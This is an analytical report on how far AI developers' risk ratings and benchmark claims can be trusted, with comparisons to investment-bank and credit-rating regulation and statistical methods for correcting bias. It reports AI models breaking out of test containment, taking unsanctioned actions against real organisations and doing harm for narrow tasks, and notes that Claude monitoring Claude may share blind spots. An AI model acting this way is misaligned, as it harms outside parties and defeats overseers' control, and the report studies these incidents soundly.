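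Coval and colleagues tested a rating by changing one number, and the rating fell sharply. Readers can't test a developer's conclusion this way if the developer states it only as "low" or "very low".

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors. Constantin reported that the gap lasted 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access during that time. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so Anthropic had no record of suspicious conversations to review.

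Anthropic then used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

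A search of 133 million exchanges from 50,000 contractors found no clear misuse. If the search would have caught anyone who misused the model, the 3/*n* rule limits the rate of misuse to about one person in 17,000. Applying the rule to exchanges instead would give a limit of about one in 44 million, but one person's exchanges aren't independent, and the danger depends on how many people want a weapon. The contractors also had no particular reason to expect unfiltered access, so even the limit of one in 17,000 might not hold for people who went looking for it.

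The February rating was too low because the report, as Anthropic later wrote, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A reader who had doubled or tripled every risk in that report would still have missed this one. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, which is a good reason to raise a rating even after finding no harm.

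Constantin's account contains no evidence that Anthropic knew about the gap in February, so this looks like an honest mistake. A conflict of interest could still have contributed, because a company that benefits from a low rating has less reason to search for dangers it hasn't thought of.

Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose as well, after several reports that had kept it in the same category.

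| Date | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |
| September 2026 | "Low" |

The series starts with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The reports don't all cover the same models or define the danger in quite the same way. By April, Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant risk with the model it had then, but that the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models. It considered the risk higher than before but kept it in the same category.

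In August, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. Constantin reported that senior people had argued for both ratings, citing a review of the draft by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic had given the model access to internal documents and messages for the review, which it then published. The review also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

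Nobody outside the company can say how much the risk rose when it went from "very low" to "low", because neither term has a stated number. If the terms meant one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, the risk would have risen tenfold, but the two figures could also be much closer together.

### What near misses can show

The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating were near misses, in which models did real but limited damage. On July 30, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic noticed only when an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models prompted it to review old tests. Constantin reported that OpenAI later disclosed that two more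 models had escaped their tests.

Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. If researchers know how often they occur, they can write

disaster rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

Suppose there are four near misses a year. People should expect a disaster about every 250 years if one near miss in 1,000 becomes a disaster, but every two and a half years if one in ten does. Counting near misses improves the estimate of how often they happen, but developers have little evidence about what fraction would become disasters, and that fraction may rise as models become more capable.

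Even an initial estimate of how often incidents happen depends heavily on what people count. Anthropic found its first three incidents among about 141,000 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute had deliberately connected that test to the internet, and the test used a different task and a broader definition of an incident. Neither rate shows how often a model would do something similar in ordinary use, especially as the testers had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general-release models.

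A near miss is stronger evidence about a particular step in a developer's argument. Anthropic's case for low risk relied partly on monitoring what its models did, yet the company had overlooked break-ins during its own tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in its models, which reasoned towards convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, so the incidents mainly showed that known faults could affect outsiders before anyone noticed.

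The number of known incidents also depends on how well the company searches. After Greg Casar, a US congressman, demanded information from Anthropic, his office sent a follow-up letter asking whether the company could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR. The first search had missed this incident, which dated from January, because it overlooked a set of tests with internet access.

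All four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built. They are a small example of how test runs can fail to be independent, since thousands of runs can share one mistake in the test setup. This also limits what we can infer from the incidents about other settings, where that mistake may not exist.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, and few companies have described such a thorough search. But Claude was looking for misbehaviour by other versions of Claude, so if they share a blind spot, searching more records won't reveal it. People or another developer's model could check a random sample of the records that Claude cleared.

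The public can't count the incidents itself, either. Constantin reported that Anthropic had removed one incident entirely from the August report, although Mythos 5 judged it among the most informative about how well aligned the company's models are. In its review, Mythos 5 argued that Anthropic could have published an account of the incident without the sensitive details.

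## What liability and disclosure rules changed

A law that punishes false reassurance can change what forecasters publish without improving what they know. Suppose a forecaster thinks a bad outcome has probability *p*. If she reassures readers and the outcome happens, she pays a penalty *M* for the missed warning. If she warns them and nothing happens, the false alarm costs her *F*. She will warn when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

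*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *F* is 10 and *M* is 30, she warns whenever *p* is above 25%. If a new law triples *M* to 90, she warns whenever *p* is above 10%, so readers get more true warnings and more false alarms. Her judgement improves only if the penalty also makes her investigate more carefully or stop favouring her client.

### The 2003 settlement with investment banks

In April 2003, American regulators reached the Global Settlement with ten large investment banks, which they accused of letting bankers pressure analysts into publishing misleading research. Two more banks settled in 2004. *Securities Research* (2012), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the penalties and other payments at more than $1.4 billion. The banks had to physically separate analysts from bankers, stop linking analysts' pay to investment banking revenue, and keep analysts out of sales pitches. They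 also had to disclose conflicts and, for several years, give customers independent research. Industry regulators had introduced similar rules for all brokers in July 2002, though looser in some respects.

Analysts became less optimistic. At one point in the boom they issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell, and by June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. But the ratio had been falling since mid-2000, two years before the new rules, so the end of the boom probably explains part of the change.

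*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared the 22 months before September 2002 with the 28 months that followed. In the later period, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Recommendations as a whole became less informative.

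A "sell" can become less informative even if analysts do a better job. Suppose ten of 100 stocks will do badly. An analyst who hates to offend companies says "sell" on only five, and four of those do badly. Under the new rules she says "sell" on 25, and nine of those do badly. The chance that a "sell" is right has fallen from 80% to 36%, but she now misses one bad stock instead of six.

This doesn't explain the overall decline, which may be partly due to a change in the rating scale. Before the settlement, analysts issued 85% of recommendations on a five-grade scale, according to a working paper co-written by the economist René Stulz. Afterwards the figure was under 20%, because most leading banks had switched to three grades. A three-grade scale gives analysts less room for strategic behaviour, but they can no longer tell investors which of two "buys" they like better.

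An earlier study, *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira 2004), was more favourable to the rules. It found that an underwriting relationship had raised the odds of an optimistic recommendation by 50%, and that this effect largely disappeared under the rules. Investors also stopped treating a "hold" from the ten original settlement banks as a disguised "sell". The study found no lasting loss of information, but its data ended in December 2003. GAO reviewed ten studies, and five of the six that looked at optimism found that it had fallen. Results on informativeness and on the accuracy of earnings forecasts were mixed.

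### Banks inside and outside the settlement

If the industry-wide rules had caused most of the improvement, banks outside the settlement should have improved too. In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Larocque (2017) describes how she, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller tested this with recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They measured how far each recommendation was from the median for the same stock, then compared affiliated analysts with the rest.

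At the 12 settlement banks, affiliated analysts' extra optimism fell by as much as 81% and had disappeared by the end of the period. The optimism that remained at first came only from analysts the banks had employed before the settlement. At banks outside the settlement, both existing and newly hired analysts stayed biased.

Kadan and colleagues had found that optimism no longer depended on affiliation. The later study covered five more years and counted debt underwriting and merger advice as conflicts, as well as share offerings, so it could detect bias that a narrower definition would miss. Its comparison is also stronger, because both groups of banks faced the same markets and industry-wide rules. But the settlement banks paid fines, suffered public exposure and accepted stricter terms all at once, and the study can't separate these effects.

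The improvement may not have been permanent. In 2014 the industry's regulator fined ten banks, seven of which had been part of the settlement, for offering favourable research to win work on a planned share offering by Toys "R" Us. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator, has since agreed to end the settlement's remaining requirements, subject to court approval (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The banks had argued that an industry rule from 2015 now deals with the same conflicts.

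### Rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 relied more on the threat of lawsuits. Rating agencies had long argued in court that ratings were opinions and therefore free speech, so investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the Act, investors needed to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The Act also gave the SEC more power to penalise agencies.

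One provision made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the documents for new bonds. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those products. The provision stayed in force for corporate bonds, but their documents no longer included any, so investors could not use their new right to sue over ratings.

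*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, covers 26,625 rating announcements on American corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012. After the Act, the odds of a "junk" rating (one below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high as before for companies with similar finances. The odds of a false warning, which the paper defines as a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades.

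| Unadjusted average | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings, as share of rating announcements | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Fall in bond price around a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Fall in share price around a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% |

Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the agencies were protecting themselves, since an agency risks a lawsuit when a bond it rated highly defaults but is rarely sued over a rating that was too low. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had little business and where Moody's and S&P had the most valuable reputations to protect.

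The false-warning result is weaker than it sounds. The table shows that the unadjusted rate of false warnings fell, and that it rose only after adjusting for the improvement in companies' finances. Few junk bonds default within any one year, so the test counts nearly every junk rating as a false warning. It therefore partly repeats the finding that ratings became harsher. A rating that implied a 5% chance of default also isn't wrong just because the bond survived.

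deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, challenged the conclusion directly. He compared ratings from 2004 to mid-2007 with those from mid-2009 to 2013, and used more measures of quality. Ratings became better at ranking companies by risk. Before the crisis, 27.1% of the bonds that defaulted had held an investment-grade rating a year earlier, and afterwards none had. Lenders nevertheless relied less on ratings when they set loan terms. deHaan's explanation was that the agencies' failures on CDOs and mortgage securities had damaged trust in their corporate ratings as well. The same loss of trust could explain why investors reacted less to downgrades.

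Later work also suggests that accuracy improved. Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act*, found that ratings predicted default better after the Act, at least partly because they followed companies' financial figures more closely. *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?* found that agencies assigned ratings more uniformly, but that the more mechanical approach lost some information. Losing some information for more uniform ratings looks worthwhile for products like CDOs, where Griffin and Tang found that an agency's judgement had favoured its clients.

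Before-and-after comparisons like these can't fully separate the Act's effects from those of the recovery that followed the financial crisis. Francesca Toscano's comparison helps a little because it covers two agencies that rated companies in the same economy. *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*, from the Mike Ilitch School of Business, reports that after the Act, S&P's ratings were lower than those of Egan-Jones, which investors pay. So the evidence that S&P became more cautious is fairly good, but the claim that ratings became less accurate is doubtful. Greater caution had drawbacks whether or not accuracy fell. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies.

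### When advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure looks like a gentler remedy, because readers who know about a conflict can allow for it themselves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar more closely, sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Participants were told about the conflict in only one of the groups that had one.

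| Adviser's reward | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| For a high guess, not disclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Disclosure led participants to discount the advice by about $2.70 more, but the advice itself rose by $4. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt entitled to exaggerate once participants had fair warning. Participants earned less with disclosure than without it.

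Cain and his co-authors reported similar results in 2011, with house prices instead of coins. Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the setting. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing advisers' interests neither hurt nor helped. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it often turned it down, and their advice improved. Advisers in most of these experiments had little money at stake and no long-term reputation to protect.

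Readers of a developer's risk report already know that the company sells the model, so another sentence about its interests would change little. The experiment is more relevant to evaluators, whose ties are less obvious and who can decline some of them. METR disclosed that a team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, but readers could not tell how much to discount the assessment as a result. Requiring evaluators to publish such ties may help mainly by encouraging them to avoid the ties in the first place.

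### The laws that reach developers' claims

Existing laws mostly regulate what a developer says or files, while licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance would make someone else responsible for checking the developer.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not misrepresent whether they follow it. The prohibition doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest underestimate like Anthropic's in February, when it overlooked the contractors' unfiltered access, would probably be exempt.

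Developers may redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. A prosecutor could therefore compare the published and unredacted versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

An early dispute showed a weakness in holding developers to rules they write themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the group had misread it. Developers can avoid such disputes by making their commitments more precise, but also by committing to less.

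In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, with the European Commission's power to fine developers scheduled to begin in August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send the Commission a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The second requirement could be valuable because developers must say in advance what would prove them wrong. But the Code allows them to estimate risks in words, so they can still call a risk "low" without giving a number, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

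Developers could face much larger costs under American securities law. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had set the previous record for an initial public offering in June. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been listed for years. OpenAI is still private, but the ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales.

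| Rule | Claims it reaches | Who can act | Potential cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's own framework | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models, and answers to the Commission's formal requests | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
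| US law on public offerings | The documents used to sell the shares | Investors and the SEC | Investors' losses, measured from no more than the offering price |
| US ban on securities fraud | Any statement that misleads investors about something important | Investors and the SEC | Investors' losses and government penalties |

Investors can sue the company over a false statement in the offering documents without showing that it meant to deceive anyone. In principle, Anthropic could owe them up to the full $81.3 billion, 81,300 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, but investors would first need to lose money. The shares opened 34% above the offering price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so they would have to fall about 25% from there before someone who paid the offering price lost money. Investors must also sue within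 three years of the offering, so a badly wrong claim about a danger that takes five years to appear could never reach a court on this basis.

Since 1995, US law has protected listed companies' forecasts from many private lawsuits if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't show that the company knew they were false. This protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Courts may still consider specific warnings in the offering documents, but a company preparing to list has good reason to leave optimistic forecasts out of those documents. Once Anthropic reports as a listed company, its forecasts can qualify for the protection, but statements about the present, such as a test score or whether a filter is switched on, never qualify.

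The law protects opinions only partly. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about offering documents, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. That reasoning fits the difference between "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's public August report and the private view that exceeding two was plausible. But a risk report isn't an offering document, and investors who sued over it would normally have to prove fraud, including that the difference mattered to the share price.

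These laws are too new, or became relevant to developers too recently, for there to be much of a record on catastrophic risk. The SEC has punished simpler false claims about AI. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 after claiming to use AI in ways they did not. Those claims were about present facts, which a regulator can check by examining the company's systems.

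### Less bias, vaguer wording or more false alarms?

The same division probably applies to developers. Liability should make them more careful about what they say about test results and which safeguards are running, since records can prove such statements false. They will most likely respond with vaguer wording when they give threshold judgements and risk estimates. Rating agencies had to choose a grade from a fixed scale, so when the law made high grades riskier, they gave lower ones. Stock analysts' employers could change the scale, and most of the leading firms adopted a coarser one. Developers have even more freedom, because they write their own categories and decide what each one means.

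False alarms are more likely in securities filings, because a company can be sued for leaving out a risk but rarely for listing one that never appears. Anthropic's November filing warned that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. The warning fits this pattern, but faster progress since August could also explain it.

A federal appeals court has ruled, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already come about. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. If they had and the company knew it, its phrase "may imminently" was too mild, but if the company honestly couldn't tell, the phrase fairly described its uncertainty.

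Small investors are the most likely to miss such distinctions. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that small traders took analysts' recommendations literally while large ones discounted them. Anthropic's offering set aside up to 20% of its shares for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). A filing full of cautious phrases may protect the company in court without showing these readers which dangers the company takes seriously.

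The Global Settlement suggests that penalising a specific developer would change its behaviour more than another general rule would. Affiliated analysts stayed biased at banks that were subject to the industry-wide rules but not the settlement. A developer that has never been penalised for a misleading claim about catastrophic risk is in a similar position to those banks, and a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation gives it little reason to fear being penalised.

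## How to correct a conflicted estimate

The law gives developers only weak reasons to be accurate about catastrophic risk, so readers have to do much of the correcting themselves. Economists typically correct analysts' forecasts by measuring the usual bias and subtracting it. This works for some of a developer's claims, mainly test scores, but for others readers have no reliable figure to subtract and need a different approach.

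### Subtract the bias, then average

The method starts with quantities that both a conflicted and an unconflicted forecaster have estimated. For test scores, the unconflicted one could be an independent organisation that ran the same tests. If *dᵢ* is the developer's figure minus the independent one in case *i*, the estimated bias is the average gap over *n* cases:

*b̂* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*) / *n*

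The reader subtracts this from a new claim *x* to get a corrected claim, *c* = *x* − *b̂*. If someone has also made an independent estimate *y* of the same quantity, the reader can average the two and give more weight to the more precise one. Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. If *v* is the variance for *c* and *u* the variance for *y*, then

combined estimate = (*c*/*v* + *y*/*u*) / (1/*v* + 1/*u*)

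Suppose a developer claims a score of 80%, and its earlier claims were 5 points too high on average. The corrected claim is 75%, with a typical error of 2 points. An outsider's rougher estimate is 71%, with a typical error of 4 points. The variances are 4 and 16, so the corrected claim gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is 74.2%, with a typical error of 1.8 points. A reader who ignored the developer's claim would have a typical error more than twice as large.

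The formula assumes that the independent estimates are unbiased. If they are biased, *b̂* measures only the difference between two biases, as in the studies of affiliated analysts. The formula also assumes that the new claim has the same bias as the old ones, that the errors in *c* and *y* are unrelated, and that the developer doesn't change its claims because readers are correcting them.

### Two corrections of analysts' forecasts

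Financial researchers have corrected expected returns in this way. Investors can work out a share's expected return from its price and expected earnings. In the simplest case, a share that costs $100 and pays out $8 a year forever returns 8%. If analysts forecast $10 instead, the return appears to be 10%.

Easton and Sommers (2007), in *Effect of Analysts' Optimism on Estimates of the Expected Rate of Return*, compared the return implied by analysts' forecasts with the return implied by companies' current earnings. The forecast-based return was 2.84 percentage points higher. Several studies had put the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe government bonds, at around 3%, so subtracting the bias would leave almost no premium.

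That figure gives every company the same weight. In a working paper with the same title, Easton and Sommers (2006) also weighted companies by market value, and the bias fell to 1.60 points because analysts were less optimistic about large companies. The corrected equity premium was then a more plausible 4.43%. Subtracting 2.84 points from an estimate for a portfolio of large companies would therefore overcorrect it.

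The comparison also assumes that analysts' optimism doesn't affect share prices because investors see through it. Easton and Sommers got similar results when they replaced the forecasts with the earnings companies later reported, which supports the assumption.

A single average ignores such differences between companies. Machine forecasts can account for them and are available before a company reports, so researchers can estimate the bias in a particular forecast in time to correct it. But the gains depend heavily on how researchers build the model. *Expectations Matter* found that 80% of the machine forecasts it evaluated failed to beat analysts. The most accurate one consistently beat them by correcting errors that were predictable from analysts' past errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the company's share price. Ham (2024), in *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine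 Learning*, found that the best machine forecast beat analysts by a meaningful amount only for small companies and longer horizons.

Economists disagree about whether complex models forecast better than simple ones. Van Binsbergen and colleagues reported that linear models, which simply add up weighted inputs, did worse than analysts, while their own more flexible model did better. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) replied in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* that linear models were just as accurate as the flexible one. They also found that a trading strategy based on the flexible model had earned 1.54% a month only because its forecasts used information from the future. Economists have not settled this question with more than a million forecasts and outcomes, so a reader with a few dozen AI scores can't justify anything more elaborate than an average.

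*Expectations Matter* also found that share prices already reflected most of the correction, though some of it took up to nine months to appear. Investors who adjust for the bias again can therefore overcorrect. Readers of AI claims can make a similar mistake if they discount a figure that an evaluator or journalist has already discounted.

### A test score

Epoch AI took one leading model from each developer and compared the developer's own score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with the score Epoch measured.

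| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

The table omits an eighth model, from Mistral, because the company had not published a score and Epoch AI used another tester's instead. No single gap was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But the developer's score was higher in six of the seven comparisons, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. Given how much the gaps vary, the 95% range for that average is roughly 0.2 to 2.1 points. A reader could reasonably take one point off a developer's GPQA Diamond score, though this would seldom change a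 decision.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by research fellow Sam Donahue, made a larger comparison and found a larger gap. It matched 194 pairs of scores across 15 tests, and developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% range 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers, so a developer's nationality is no reason for a bigger discount.

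However, the 5-point figure should be treated with caution. SPAR's *How We Built This* shows an example with a gap of 0.2 points and calls it typical of the average, which is inconsistent with an average of 5.0. Where developers hadn't published their test settings, the project relied on a language model to judge whether two scores were comparable. The project's own audit found 27 methodological problems.

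The figure would be of limited use even if it were exact. If the pairs are independent, the published range implies that individual gaps vary by about 11 points around the average, so subtracting 5 from a single score would reduce the typical error only from about 12 points to 11.

Much of this variation probably comes from how people run the tests. In 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to the settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

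The difference can be much larger on tests that require many steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with a standard harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages its memory. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure.

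An independent organisation measured both scores, so a reader shouldn't subtract the 37-point difference as exaggeration. The standard harness score is better for comparing models from different developers under the same conditions. The other score is more relevant to a customer who will use those memory features.

Developers can also report results from the most flattering setting. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across six levels of reasoning effort. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a draft of the announcement listed 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at the highest level. The published figure is 1.3 points higher and matches the result at a lower level that happened to do better. That increase is about as large as the average gap in Epoch AI's comparison. OpenAI stated openly that its scores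 were "the maximum at any effort".

OpenAI revised several other scores within about a day of the launch, and not always in its own favour. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. The figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points.

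For most scores, a reader can't calculate a gap because only one party has reported a result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found this for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a test it examined. In 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, just over half of the results differed by more than 5%. On combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders gave only 17% of them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on downloadable models included any third-party evaluation.

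### A claimed research speed-up

Nobody has a set of paired estimates for how much AI speeds up a developer's research. The nearest thing to a pair is Anthropic's private figure of just under two and METR's later estimate of about two, but both relied on Anthropic's data. The direction of any bias is also unclear.

A reader can still allow for bias by treating it as an unknown quantity with an average *μ* and a standard deviation *τ*. If the claim is *x* and its ordinary random error has a standard deviation *σ*, then

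midpoint = *x* − *μ*

standard deviation = √(*σ*² + *τ*²)

When the direction of the bias is unknown, its mean *μ* is close to zero but its standard deviation *τ* isn't. Suppose a developer says its research is going 1.8 times as fast as before, with a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.1. If the reader thinks the bias could go either way and sets *τ* to 0.3, the midpoint stays at 1.8 but the range widens to between 1.1 and 2.5. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 rises from 9% to 28%.

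Guessing the direction of the developer's bias adds little, and widening the range around the estimate matters much more. A reader who sees a 60% chance that the developer overstated the figure by 0.3, and a 40% chance that it understated the figure by 0.3, should lower the midpoint by only 0.06.

A wide range would be reasonable even if nobody had a stake in the answer, because a measured speed-up on some tasks says little about overall progress. If AI makes a share *h* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

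1 / (1 − *h* + *h*/*k*)

Suppose AI makes some research tasks five times as fast. If those tasks make up 30% of the work, research as a whole goes 1.3 times as fast, and if they make up 70%, it goes 2.3 times as fast. Researchers may honestly disagree about the share.

A model could do well on a test of machine learning research without being able to automate AI research. Epoch AI noted that the tasks in one such test, RE-Bench, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code.

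Averaging the developer's estimate with an evaluator's may not narrow the range much. If two equally precise estimates have independent errors, averaging them reduces the typical error by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both estimates rely on the same internal records, averaging reduces it by only 5%. The precision formula assumes a correlation of zero, so using it when errors are this correlated would make the reader far too confident.

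### A safety clearance

When a developer or its evaluator clears a model as safe, there is no number to subtract a bias from. The correction has to change how much the clearance affects the reader's estimate of danger. Let *π* be the share of models that are unsafe, *q* the share of unsafe models that pass the check, and *t* the share of safe models that pass. The chance that a model is unsafe after passing is

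*πq* / (*πq* + (1 − *π*)*t*)

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. All the checkers below pass 95% of the 900 safe models, which is 855.

| Checker | Unsafe models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: passes 10% of unsafe models | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| Lenient: passes 60% of unsafe models | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |
| Equally likely to be honest or lenient | 35 on average | 890 on average | 3.9% |
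| Useless: passes 95% of unsafe models | 95 | 950 | 10% |

The honest and lenient checkers give the same verdict on more than 94% of models, so a reader who sees mostly passes can hardly tell them apart. But a model that the lenient checker passes is more than five times as likely to be unsafe as one that the honest checker passes. That ratio stays close to six when unsafe models are rarer, so a reader can judge the effect of leniency without knowing exactly how common unsafe models are.

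To find out how lenient a checker is, someone could give it models deliberately made unsafe. Five would be enough to help tell apart the two checkers in the example, since the honest one would catch all five 59% of the time and the lenient one only 1%. Showing that a checker is very good would take many more, because one that caught 20 out of 20 might still miss up to about 15%, by the 3/*n* rule. The deliberately unsafe models might also be easier to catch than a model that became unsafe by accident.

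### When a discount makes the estimate worse

Subtracting an estimated bias introduces an error of its own, because *b̂* comes from a limited number of pairs. If the gaps have a standard deviation *s*, the correction adds *s*²/*n* to the expected squared error. Leaving the bias *b* alone adds *b*². The correction is therefore worthwhile only if

*n* > *s*² / *b*²

When gaps vary by 11 points, as in the SPAR data, correcting a bias of 5 points requires at least five pairs, while a bias of 1 point requires more than 120. Epoch AI's gaps varied by only about 1 point, so its seven pairs may be enough for one test. Using pairs from another test, or from models tested under different settings, could make the estimate worse.

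Comparing more pairs of developer and independent results doesn't correct a bias that both share. If a model has learned the answers to a test during training, an outsider who repeats the test will get the same inflated score. The gap between the two scores will be zero, although the model is less capable than either score suggests.

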